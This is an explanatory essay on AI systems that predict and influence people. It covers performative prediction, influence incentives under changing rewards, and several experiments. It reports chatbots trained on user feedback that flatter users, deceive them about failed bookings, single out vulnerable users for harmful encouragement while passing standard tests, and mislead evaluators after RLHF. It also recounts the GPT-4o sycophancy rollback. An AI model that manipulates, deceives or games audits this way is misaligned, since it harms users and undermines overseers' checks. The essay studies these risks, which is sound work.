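# AI systems that model and predict people: the risks of influence and the choice of goals

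## What it means for an AI system to model people

Many AI systems work by predicting people. A video service estimates which clip a viewer will watch to the end, and companies train chatbots on estimates of which answer a reader will prefer. These predictions are often useful to the people being predicted, since it is hard to serve someone without some idea of what they want. They also create risks of manipulation and loss of privacy. Manipulation is influence that is illegitimate in its means or aims, though people disagree about how much that covers. Privacy is at risk because a good enough predictor can deduce facts about people that they never disclosed.

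A human model is any part of an AI system that represents how people think, judge, want or act. Engineers build some human models on purpose, but others form as a by-product of training for something else. These are harder to inspect or remove because nobody decided where to put them.

The simplest way for an AI system to model people is to predict their choices explicitly. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses the running example of a video platform that estimates how long a viewer will watch a channel from facts about both.

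Chatbot developers commonly build a model of human approval. They show raters two answers to the same question, record which one each rater prefers, and train a model to predict those preferences. The model represents what people approve of when they rate an answer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score highly on it.

A language model also contains implicit knowledge of people that nobody set out to put there. In its first stage of training, it learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. People wrote most of that text, so predicting it well requires learning a good deal about how people reason and where they go wrong. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that language models predict volunteers' behaviour in psychology experiments better straight after this stage than after developers have turned them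 into assistants.

### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

How a system uses its model of people depends on its objective, the quantity its designers train it to maximise. Designers might want to maximise the benefit to users, but server logs don't record that, so they use a measurable proxy instead, such as clicks, watch time or thumbs-up ratings.

A proxy that works tolerably well can stop tracking its target when a system optimises hard for it. Among ordinary news articles, people mostly click on the ones they find interesting. But a system that searches thousands of headlines for the most clickable will favour anything that raises clicks, including a headline that promises something the article does not contain. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. Approval models can fail in the same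 way, since an answer can please a rater just by sounding right.

### Predicting an outcome and steering it

Unlike a weather forecast, a prediction about people can change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. When a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it and so helps make the prediction true. When a navigation service predicts a clear road, drivers switch to that road and fill it, which makes the prediction false. Some predictions are intended to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, gives the example of medical prediction, where a timely warning of illness is meant to prevent it.

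In 1928, long before machine learning, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that publishing an economic forecast would change the economy and so make the forecast wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed mathematically that a published prediction can still come true. Let ŷ be the published prediction and R(ŷ) the outcome after people react to it, both numbers between 0 and 1. The prediction comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ). If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump, its graph must meet the line where the outcome equals the prediction, so at least one prediction would come true if published.

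That keeps the forecast accurate, but doesn't ensure a good outcome. Several different predictions may each come true if published, some much worse for the people concerned than others, and a forecaster judged only on accuracy has no reason to prefer the better ones. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves a modern counterpart: social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect them, but the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

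Perdomo and several colleagues brought the subject into machine learning in 2020, under the name performative prediction. Their framework drops the standard assumption that data come from a fixed source and lets the source depend on the model in use.

Suppose a service has 100 users, each of whom will watch either a comedy or a drama tonight. Seventy will choose the comedy, but nothing in the service's data shows which seventy. The best available forecast is "comedy" for everyone, which is right 70% of the time. Suppose the service then puts comedies at the top of the home screen and moves dramas far down, and after some weeks 90 of the 100 users choose the comedy. The same forecast is now right 90% of the time. Its accuracy rose because the users became more alike, even though the service has no better information about them than before.

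The service could have reached the same 90% by finding a clue, say what each user watched the night before, that picks out most of the people who want a drama. On a chart of accuracy the two improvements look identical. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them with a line of algebra. Let φ be the old model and θ the new one, and let D(φ) and D(θ) be the way people behave under each. Then:

error of θ on D(θ) = error of θ on D(φ) + (error of θ on D(θ) − error of θ on D(φ))

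The term before the brackets measures learning, which is how well the new model fits people as they were. The bracketed term measures steering, which is how much of the error disappeared because people changed. In the home-screen case, the sum is 10 = 30 + (10 − 30), so the whole gain is steering. With the clue, it is 10 = 10 + 0, so none of the gain is steering. Anyone who has kept data from before the new model's release can estimate the learning term by testing the model on that data.

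How much a firm can gain by steering people depends on how far it can move them. Hardt and colleagues call this the firm's performative power, and define it as the largest average change in users' behaviour that any of the firm's possible actions could cause. If a switched choice counts as 1, the service above has a performative power of at least 0.2, since at least 20 of its 100 users switched. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can do only slightly better than it would by plain learning. In their simplified market model, a monopolist has more power if it can personalise, and competition reduces that power, sometimes to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes.

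A model can influence the behaviour it predicts without anyone planning it. Companies routinely retrain their models on new data, which the old model has already influenced. If people's behaviour is not too sensitive to the model, and certain other conditions hold, repeated retraining settles on a model that looks optimal on data it helped to shape. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken such stable points to echo chambers. For example, if a service's recommendations filled its logs with comedies, retraining on those logs would confirm its forecast that users watch comedies.

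*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating all this as a case of Goodhart's law. In the example, if the service's goal was accurate predictions, the proxy never diverged from the target. The service achieved its goal, and the harm was to the users' tastes.

*4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, an essay on AI and human values, argues that the pressure on systems that predict people tends to be towards making them more uniform. It imagines an assistant that improves its record by narrowing someone's tastes until they only ever ask for burger and fries. A commenter objects that most recommender systems just pick the item most likely to get the next click, without regard to what the viewer will be like later, and that clickbait may well make people less predictable. A system with another objective could even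 do better by making people more erratic, if they became erratic in a way that increased its reward. The objection seems right, because an accuracy objective favours uniformity when the system can influence people, but other objectives will favour other changes.

### How well systems predict people now

The best-known attempt at a general predictor of human behaviour is Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, in which about 60,000 participants made more than 10 million choices.

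For the main test, they held back the data from a tenth of the participants and had Centaur predict each choice from the experiment's text and that person's earlier choices. The score, negative log-likelihood, is lower when a model puts more probability on what the person actually did. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and psychological models designed for particular experiments 0.56. This means Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of about 64% on (geometric) average, a modest gain over the psychological models' 57%. Centaur also beat Llama on tasks outside its training data, including logical reasoning problems. Centaur's developers acknowledge that the data lean towards learning and decision tasks, come mostly from participants in rich Western countries, and include little information on how individuals differ.

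Critics have questioned both the test and how its results were interpreted. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note that the comparison disadvantages older psychological models, which researchers usually fit to each individual. Their main objection is that predicting a person's next choice from all the earlier ones is much easier than behaving like a person from the start. In a task where the better of two options switches halfway through, a rule that repeats the last choice will predict most of a person's moves correctly, but a simulated player following that rule gets stuck. When Centaur had to play on its own, it adapted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs not at all. On a card-sorting test absent from its training, a specialised model beat it at both prediction and simulation. The two teams also disagree about a gambling task that both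 simulated. Binz and colleagues reported human-like exploration, while Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more turns left.

Other failures are odder. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times quite unlike a person's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that Centaur recalls more digits than a person would and responds at superhuman speed.

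Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur could predict people's choices without relying on the task instructions. On four tasks, they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur did worse than with the original text but still predicted people better than the specialised models did, which suggests that it relied on statistical patterns in the record of choices and made little use of the instructions.

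Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested that suspicion more widely, using eight smaller models trained the way Centaur was and 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance, much as Liu and Ding would expect. But when Oh and Gobet blanked out what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, performance fell below chance. So these smaller models do use the content of the task, though Oh and Gobet did not run the test on Centaur itself.

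Predicting people in familiar situations now takes little computing power, but it is still hard in unfamiliar ones. Oh and Gobet also found that, with enough adjustable parameters in the added training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on the held-out participants of Psych-101. On eighteen new experiments, however, only three of the fourteen models they trained beat the best ordinary language model in the study.

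For the larger Psych-201 collection, Binz and colleagues gathered data from about 208,000 participants and used it to compare base language models with the assistants built from them. The assistants almost always predicted people slightly worse, and the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 family of models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Giving a model a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details made almost no difference to its predictions of that individual. Centaur still predicted people better than its base model on tasks that were new to it, by 0.28 standard deviations. These effects are small and come only from experiments and open models, so they are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

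Other researchers train models to imitate human thinking instead of forecasting recorded choices. *HumanLLM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes 244 psychological patterns, such as overconfidence or the feeling that everyone is watching, and uses other AI systems to write 11,359 scenarios in which the patterns combine or conflict. On scenes that mix several patterns, the paper's 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.3 on a scale from −100 to 100, and an ordinary model four times its size scored 65.8. The smaller model had no advantage on single patterns, and Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose Google model without the special training, beat it on both measures. The scores measure how convincingly a model portrays textbook psychology, because an AI judge marks each performance against a checklist and the test uses no record of what real people did.

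Some of these weaknesses should hardly reassure anyone worried about influence. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical doubts about treating Centaur as a step towards a theory of the mind, but a system can exploit a regularity without explaining it. The trouble with free-running simulation is more reassuring, because a plan to change someone over several weeks depends on predicting a long chain of responses. However, a system that sees each response as it comes needs less foresight. A commercial platform is in that position, with a long record of each user's behaviour and control over what they see next.

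### Which goal?

Better prediction does not settle what the prediction is for. Which goal should a system have that can predict people this well, and that may score better by changing them? Five answers have serious defenders:

- Give the most powerful systems goals that do not require knowledge of people, and keep human models out of them as far as possible.
- Have the system model people in order to serve their preferences, while it stays uncertain about what those preferences are.
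- Aim it at people's welfare, or at what they would endorse after reflection with good information, even where that differs from what they click on or approve now.
- Let it know what it knows about people, but design the objective so that influencing them earns nothing.
- Make it protect people's ability to choose and act for themselves, whatever they go on to choose.

Others would restrict what data a system may hold about people and how anyone may use it, because they think the system's goal is the wrong place to intervene.

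## Why rewarding a person's reaction rewards changing the person

A system rewarded for people's reactions can get more reward by changing the people, and all five goals respond to this problem. Whether changing people brings more reward than giving them what they already like depends on how easy they are to change, how much more reward the system gets from them once changed, and how far ahead it plans.

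### How a system plans for reward

Researchers usually describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. This has states (the situations that can arise), actions (what the system can do), a transition rule for the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores each step. For a video service, the state might be what a viewer has watched so far, the action might be which video to show next, and the reward might be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

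A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is the horizon. A myopic system has a horizon of 1, so it counts only the next reward. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that search for a good policy by trial and error.

The reward function in this picture never changes. That's fine for chess, where checkmate is worth the same at the end of the game as at the start, but people change their minds. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should obey. If its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction,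 it could also soothe her worries about her health until she eats badly without guilt. She would then be truly satisfied, though the outcome might have horrified her when she made the first request.

To deal with such cases, Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It adds a variable θ (theta) for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how they evaluate what happens, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so a person can score the same event differently at different times. The transition rule covers θ as well as the outside world, so the system's actions can change the person who is scoring them.

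Someone now has to decide which version of the person does the scoring. An obvious choice is to score each step by the person as they are at that step, which gives the real-time objective:

U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over t from 0 to H − 1

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action and θₜ is the person's cognitive state at that moment. The idea has some appeal, since the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. A company adopts roughly this objective, perhaps without noticing, when it uses reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks, because each click reflects the user's cognitive state at the time. But the sum depends on θₜ, which the system can change.

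One could treat θ as part of the state and use an ordinary reward function instead of a new formalism. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective of the kind they consider can be rewritten this way, but the rewriting doesn't help anyone choose the objective. If Alice's tastes are part of the state, the designer still has to decide whether to score the fast food by her earlier tastes or her later ones.

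### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can either show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a believer by the next step, or do nothing. If it does nothing, Bob stays his ordinary self, or goes back to it if he had become a believer.

Ordinary Bob scores a step of conspiracy content at −100 and a step of inaction at 10. Bob the believer scores conspiracy content at 100 and inaction at −100. Under the real-time objective, the first step of conspiracy content scores −100 because ordinary Bob is still the one scoring it. Every later one scores 100 because the first has made him a believer.

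| Horizon | Influence at every step | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over H steps, constant influence earns 100H − 200 and inaction earns 10H, so influence earns more when 90H > 200, which is true for three or more steps. If ordinary Bob scored all ten steps, constant influence would earn −1,000 instead of 800.

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the person. A policy influences the person if it makes any sequence of cognitive states more or less likely than it would be if the system always did nothing, which they call the inaction baseline. With these numbers, the real-time objective creates an influence incentive at horizons of 3 or more, where the only optimal policy makes Bob a believer. At a horizon of 2 there is no incentive, because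 the best policy leaves him alone.

An objective can create an influence incentive without any intention to influence people. If designers rewarded a system only for acting at random, and random actions happened to change people, that objective would create an influence incentive too, even though the reward doesn't refer to people. Some earlier definitions would count this as an accidental side effect. Carroll and colleagues prefer a broader definition that includes it, because side effects on people can also do harm.

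The definition also covers good influence. Carroll and colleagues reuse Bob's numbers for Diana, who is on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise, but is glad it did once she has started. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and Bob's system to leave him alone. An influence incentive is therefore a reason to look closely at a system, but deciding whether the influence is bad requires further argument.

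The baseline can also be hard to define. An assistant can do nothing by staying silent, but a news feed has to put something at the top. In another example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

A system can influence a person without persuading them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person playing a cooking game in which each soup takes three deliveries of onions and one of a plate. At first the person enjoys only delivering plates, but they come to like whichever job they do. A robot that maximises the person's enjoyment in real time would do better with a partner who enjoys delivering onions, since each soup would then bring three enjoyable deliveries instead of one. It could get such a partner by blocking the plates until the person gives up and delivers onions.

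### Is Bob's case rigged?

A defender of the real-time objective could say that if Bob enjoys his new beliefs that much, turning him into a believer is the right thing to do. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes that we can add up a person's scores over time and that a point from one version of Bob is worth the same as a point from another. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

The defender could also say that the numbers are unrealistic. If ordinary Bob is so opposed to becoming a believer, he should score the first step far below −100, and lower still when the horizon is long. But if he may adjust his score to block the influence, believer Bob may adjust his own score to restore it, and the adjustments would never end.

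The defender is right that the result depends on the numbers, but for systems trained on clicks this objection matters less than it seems to. A click records that someone wanted something at that moment, but not how much they would once have objected to becoming someone who wants it. Even if ordinary Bob's true score for the first step were −1,000,000, the server log would show only that he skipped a video.

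Scoring the system by the judgment of a different version of the person does not easily solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either risks rewarding unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

### How the planning horizon matters

Bob's example suggests that influence becomes more attractive as a system plans further ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple class of cases in their Theorem 1. The person has two possible cognitive states, the system can move them from the first to the second, the change can't be reversed, and nothing happens by chance. Suppose that in the long run the system can get more reward per step from the changed person than it ever could by leaving them unchanged. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy under the real-time objective changes the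 person.

This works because the penalty for changing someone comes once, while the gain comes at every later step. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he returns to his old self if the system does nothing, but the arithmetic is similar. If ordinary Bob scored the first step at −10,000 instead of −100, influence would still have the higher total from the 113th step. A service that picks a new clip every minute would get there in under two hours. A strong objection at the start only delays the point at which influence has the higher total, unless the objection grows with the horizon.

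The theorem might suggest keeping horizons short, but earlier researchers disagreed about whether that helps. Some argued for myopic systems, while others found cases where a one-step horizon creates the incentive to influence people or a longer one removes it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by distinguishing three effects of a longer horizon.

A system trained over a longer horizon can learn more kinds of influence. If it takes twenty conversations to talk someone into a new political outlook, a system whose training episodes last five conversations can't finish within an episode, so it can't learn that doing so earns reward.

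A longer horizon also gives influence more time to increase the system's reward. While a system is influencing someone, it gives up the reward it could have earned by simply serving them. Bob's system can influence him from the first step, but with a horizon of one or two steps, it earns less reward by doing so than by serving him.

The remaining effect is the opposite, because a longer horizon can include later losses that a short one leaves out. Carroll and colleagues' example is clickbait, which gets more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned about the recommendations. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ordinary news earns 5 points a day. Clickbait earns 8 on the first day, but the disillusioned user then gives only 1 point a day whatever the system shows. Clickbait earns more over one day (8 points to 5), but less over two days (9 to 10) and three (10 to 15). A myopic system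 would serve the clickbait, while a system that plans for a week would avoid it until the final day, when the later losses fall outside the period it counts. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

These effects can combine. Some influence needs preparation, earns high reward for a while and then wears off, so it is optimal only at intermediate horizons. A designer who shortens the horizon to prevent manipulation may therefore remove one kind of influence and encourage another. Bob and the clickbait reader differ in how they react once they have changed. The disillusioned reader clicks less, so a system with a long enough horizon has an incentive not to disillusion them. Bob brings in more reward after he becomes a believer, so a longer horizon only strengthens the incentive to change him.

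### Recommenders with simulated users

All this concerns optimal policies, which real training may never find. A system could have an incentive to influence people and still be too crude to act on it. Several of the same researchers had already looked for this behaviour in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which trained recommenders on simulated users.

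The experiment represents each user's taste as a direction, like a compass bearing, and items closer to that direction are more engaging to the user. At each step the user picks one item from a selection, usually one they like. Their taste then drifts towards whatever they expect to find more rewarding, given what the system has been showing them. All the users start with tastes near 130 degrees, but the researchers made users choose less randomly when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees. A recommender gets more engagement from people who choose less randomly, so it can increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

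The study compared a myopic recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. It also included a version of the long-horizon recommender trained with a penalty for moving people away from their initial tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The table scores users' choices under each system, first by their tastes at the time and then by those other two sets of tastes.

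| Whose taste scores the choices | Myopic | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's taste at that moment | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The taste they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' tastes far from where they started and close to one another. Judged by users' initial tastes, the items they ended up choosing had no value. This wasn't forced by a shortage of suitable items, because a penalised version trained in the same environment served those initial tastes well, with about 30% less engagement. The myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same direction as the unpenalised long-horizon one, but less far, so a short horizon reduced the problem here without removing it.

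The researchers also trained recommenders on a predictive model of the users instead of on the users themselves. The model had learned only from logs of what users saw and picked, the kind of data a real service holds. When tested on the original simulated users, the resulting long-horizon recommender scored 6.40 on engagement and −1.24 by the users' initial tastes. A model that predicts people's choices well enough can therefore be used to train another system to shift those choices.

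The same model can help people catch the problem before release by forecasting how a new recommender would change users. In this experiment, it ranked the recommenders it was used to evaluate in the right order, but it overestimated the harmful one's score. Measured by users' initial tastes, the estimate was 1.28 and the true score was −0.08.

These users were all simulated. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users, and that not every real setting will be like that. The experiment shows that standard training methods can produce a system that finds and uses opportunities to change users when they exist, but it can't show how often real services offer such opportunities.

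### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Developers can also reward chatbots for people's reactions by training them on users' ratings. Companies have reason to do this because a thumbs-up is free to collect and reflects what their own customers like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what this training might lead to in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

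They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models rated its answers as those users would, and training made the well-rated kinds of answer more likely and the badly rated kinds less likely. The next round used the updated model. The researchers ran this in four settings:

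- **Therapy.** Users say they want to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and reward the chatbot for supporting them.
- **Booking.** Users ask for a ticket or a table, the booking tool fails, and they can't see that it failed.
- **Advice.** Users are unsure whether to try something harmful, and if they do try it they have a good time and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
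- **Politics.** Users ask about a contested topic in a way that gives away their own opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings and grew more extreme with training. In a talk on the work, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) describes Dora, a simulated user with a lottery addiction who is thinking of stealing money to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot told her that she was only borrowing against her future winnings, and helped her plan how to get away with the theft. In the booking setting, the chatbot learned to report bookings that it hadn't made. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under the same training.

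Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, since it may be unrealistic for all of them to reward harmful answers. Most gave a thumbs-up only to responsible advice. Even when just 2% were "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval, the chatbot learned to pick them out and give them harmful encouragement while treating everyone else properly. It identified them from descriptions of users' characters. In the main version, those descriptions implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without those hints.

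We should expect this from the reward, because a chatbot scores highest by encouraging only the 2% of users who approve of it, which requires telling them apart from the other 98%. This targeting also makes the harm hard to find. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original model.

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, and in general it did not work well even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer unwarranted confidence.

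The other remedy was to have a second language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but it had side effects. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming false successes and began talking people out of booking. In Carroll's example, a user wanted tickets for an international film festival, and the chatbot warned that reading so many subtitles would be tiring. Such a warning earns approval without a lie that the filter would catch. He compares this to whack-a-mole, since each filter removes one behaviour but the chatbot is still rewarded for finding another.

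Reading the chatbot's reasoning may not help much either. When the researchers let a trained model reason before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful answer as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning and warn that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

All of this happened in conversations of only one or two turns. A rating given after the answer can reward influence even over so short a horizon, unlike the real-time objective in Bob's example. Carroll, Foote and colleagues liken this kind of training to letting the person's final state score every step. If Bob, now a believer, scores the step that converted him, the system gets 100 for influencing him once and 10 for leaving him alone. The initial penalty disappears, and influence earns more reward from the first step. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps,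 but the training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much, so their work doesn't test the prediction that longer planning makes influence worse.

The four settings differ in how well they show that such training changes people. In the therapy and politics settings, users already hold the views that the chatbot flatters, and the conversation ends after one reply, so the chatbot gets its reward by exploiting them as they are. In the booking setting, it gets its reward by giving people a false belief or changing their plans. The advice setting is closest to Bob's case, because the chatbot gets higher ratings later by changing what the user does now. There, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of whatever the user was considering. However, this is also the setting whose feedback Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

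No real people took part in this experiment either. Williams and colleagues considered a study with real users too costly and ethically doubtful, since it would have repeatedly exposed people to harmful advice. They argue that the simulation only needs to be right about a small minority of users, which is fair given the 2% result. They also cite a user study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on the approval of human raters produced models that misled people into accepting wrong answers to factual and coding questions. That study used real raters, though the stakes were lower. Williams and colleagues expect ordinary users to be easier to exploit than paid raters, because a chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge it but may have a good deal about a user.

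### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, something similar happened to real users of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

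OpenAI put much of the blame on its training signals. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that such ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

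*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company's offline tests before release missed the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, and the favourable results persuaded it to go ahead with the release. Like the training, those tests relied on users' short-term reactions, which are a poor way to detect problems in a model that has learned to win people's approval.

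This case is the best evidence in this section that training on ordinary users' reactions can push a widely used chatbot towards pleasing people in ways its developer considers harmful. But the explanation comes from OpenAI, and the update changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The case is much weaker evidence that such training changes people, because these accounts don't measure whether users' beliefs or habits changed. They also don't measure whether the model treated vulnerable users differently from others.

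OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. If people tire of flattery as they do of clickbait, this should help, because their dissatisfaction will lower the reward. But some users may grow fond of a chatbot that always takes their side, and come to rely on it. Like Alice, they would end up satisfied, and a system trained on the high satisfaction they report months later would be rewarded for changing other users in the same way.

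## The case for keeping human models out of powerful systems

It is hard to manipulate people without knowing something about them, so one way to prevent an AI system from doing so is to keep it ignorant of them. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) asked safety researchers to put more effort into powerful AI systems that work without human models. Most proposals for safe AI rely on such models, because the system has to learn what people want from what they say, choose or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant neither asked researchers to abandon those proposals nor claimed that their arguments were decisive. But they thought designers should decide early whether to use human models, because a system that relies on them needs very good ones, and a system that would be safer without them should have none.

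### Audits that depend on human judgement

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a city that wants a powerful AI system to design its public transport. The engineers don't fully trust the system, so they first run it in isolation on data from an invented city, and then on more unusual data to see how it performs. Each time, it produces a sensible-looking design, with figures and arguments in its favour. The engineers then have to decide whether to use the system for the real city.

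Engineers' approval of an AI system's transport design is better evidence that the design is good if the system has information about transport but none about people. Such a system has no way to aim for designs that merely look good, so a design that looks good probably is. A system with a model of human approval may have found a bad design that appeals to the engineers, and such designs may be easier to find than good ones. Inspecting the design more closely may not help, because the system has modelled the judgement the engineers are using to check it.

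Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that half of the system's designs are good, and that the engineers approve 90% of the good designs and a fraction f of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is then:

0.9 / (0.9 + f)

If f is 0.2, the chance is 82%. If the system learns which flaws the engineers overlook and f rises to 0.7, the chance falls to 56%. A defender of human models could reply that a system that understands passengers will produce more good designs. That would help, but in this example the share of good designs would have to rise from 50% to about 78% to bring the chance back to 82%.

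Leaving out the human model doesn't entirely remove the problem. Engineers who keep rejecting bad designs and revising the system may end up with one whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure toward hidden flaws to be weaker than the pressure from training against a model of human approval, because it acts only when people audit a new version, not throughout training.

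Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, came close to testing the argument on real people. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on a model of human approval.) They trained small language models on two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

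For the questions, the reward came from a model of human judgement trained on either people's evaluations of similar answers or the preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, Wen and colleagues rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because they had found that evaluators mostly relied on their own simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
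|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the outputs were barely more correct. On the questions, the models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. On the programs, they wrote code that was harder to read, and some of their faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though training had never used those tests. The reward had only imitated how people tend to test programs, so a developer can't make an audit independent just by keeping the auditors' checks secret.

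However, the study also gives a reason to doubt that human models are always the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Those models had also learned from human text, so they presumably had similar implicit knowledge of people, but nothing rewarded them for matching a model of human judgement. A developer can measure a program's correctness with thorough tests, but nobody can do that for a transit system before building it, so the case for keeping the auditors' judgement out of the system is stronger there.

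The transit example is complicated because the passengers are people, as Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge. A designer has to know when passengers travel and how far they will walk to a stop. The system might still not need a model of the engineers' judgement, which is the knowledge that undermines the audit, but a capable system could infer a good deal about engineers from what it knows about commuters.

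### Bugs, manipulation and simulated people

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. If a bug reversed the sign of a system's objective, the system would minimise what it should maximise. A system meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, but one meant to satisfy people's preferences would work to frustrate them. Even with a correct objective, poor security could be dangerous. Anyone who wanted something from a system designed to protect people's welfare could threaten to hurt them, but that threat would have no effect on a system whose objective didn't involve people.

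Leaving human models out of a system can also cause accidents. When designers write an objective by hand, they usually omit things people care about, and a system without a model of people cannot detect the omission. Kumar and Garrabrant recognise this as one reason researchers want machines to work out more of the objective themselves. Their claim is about the worst outcomes, which they think depend on information about people. A design without human models could make those outcomes less likely while making lesser accidents more common.

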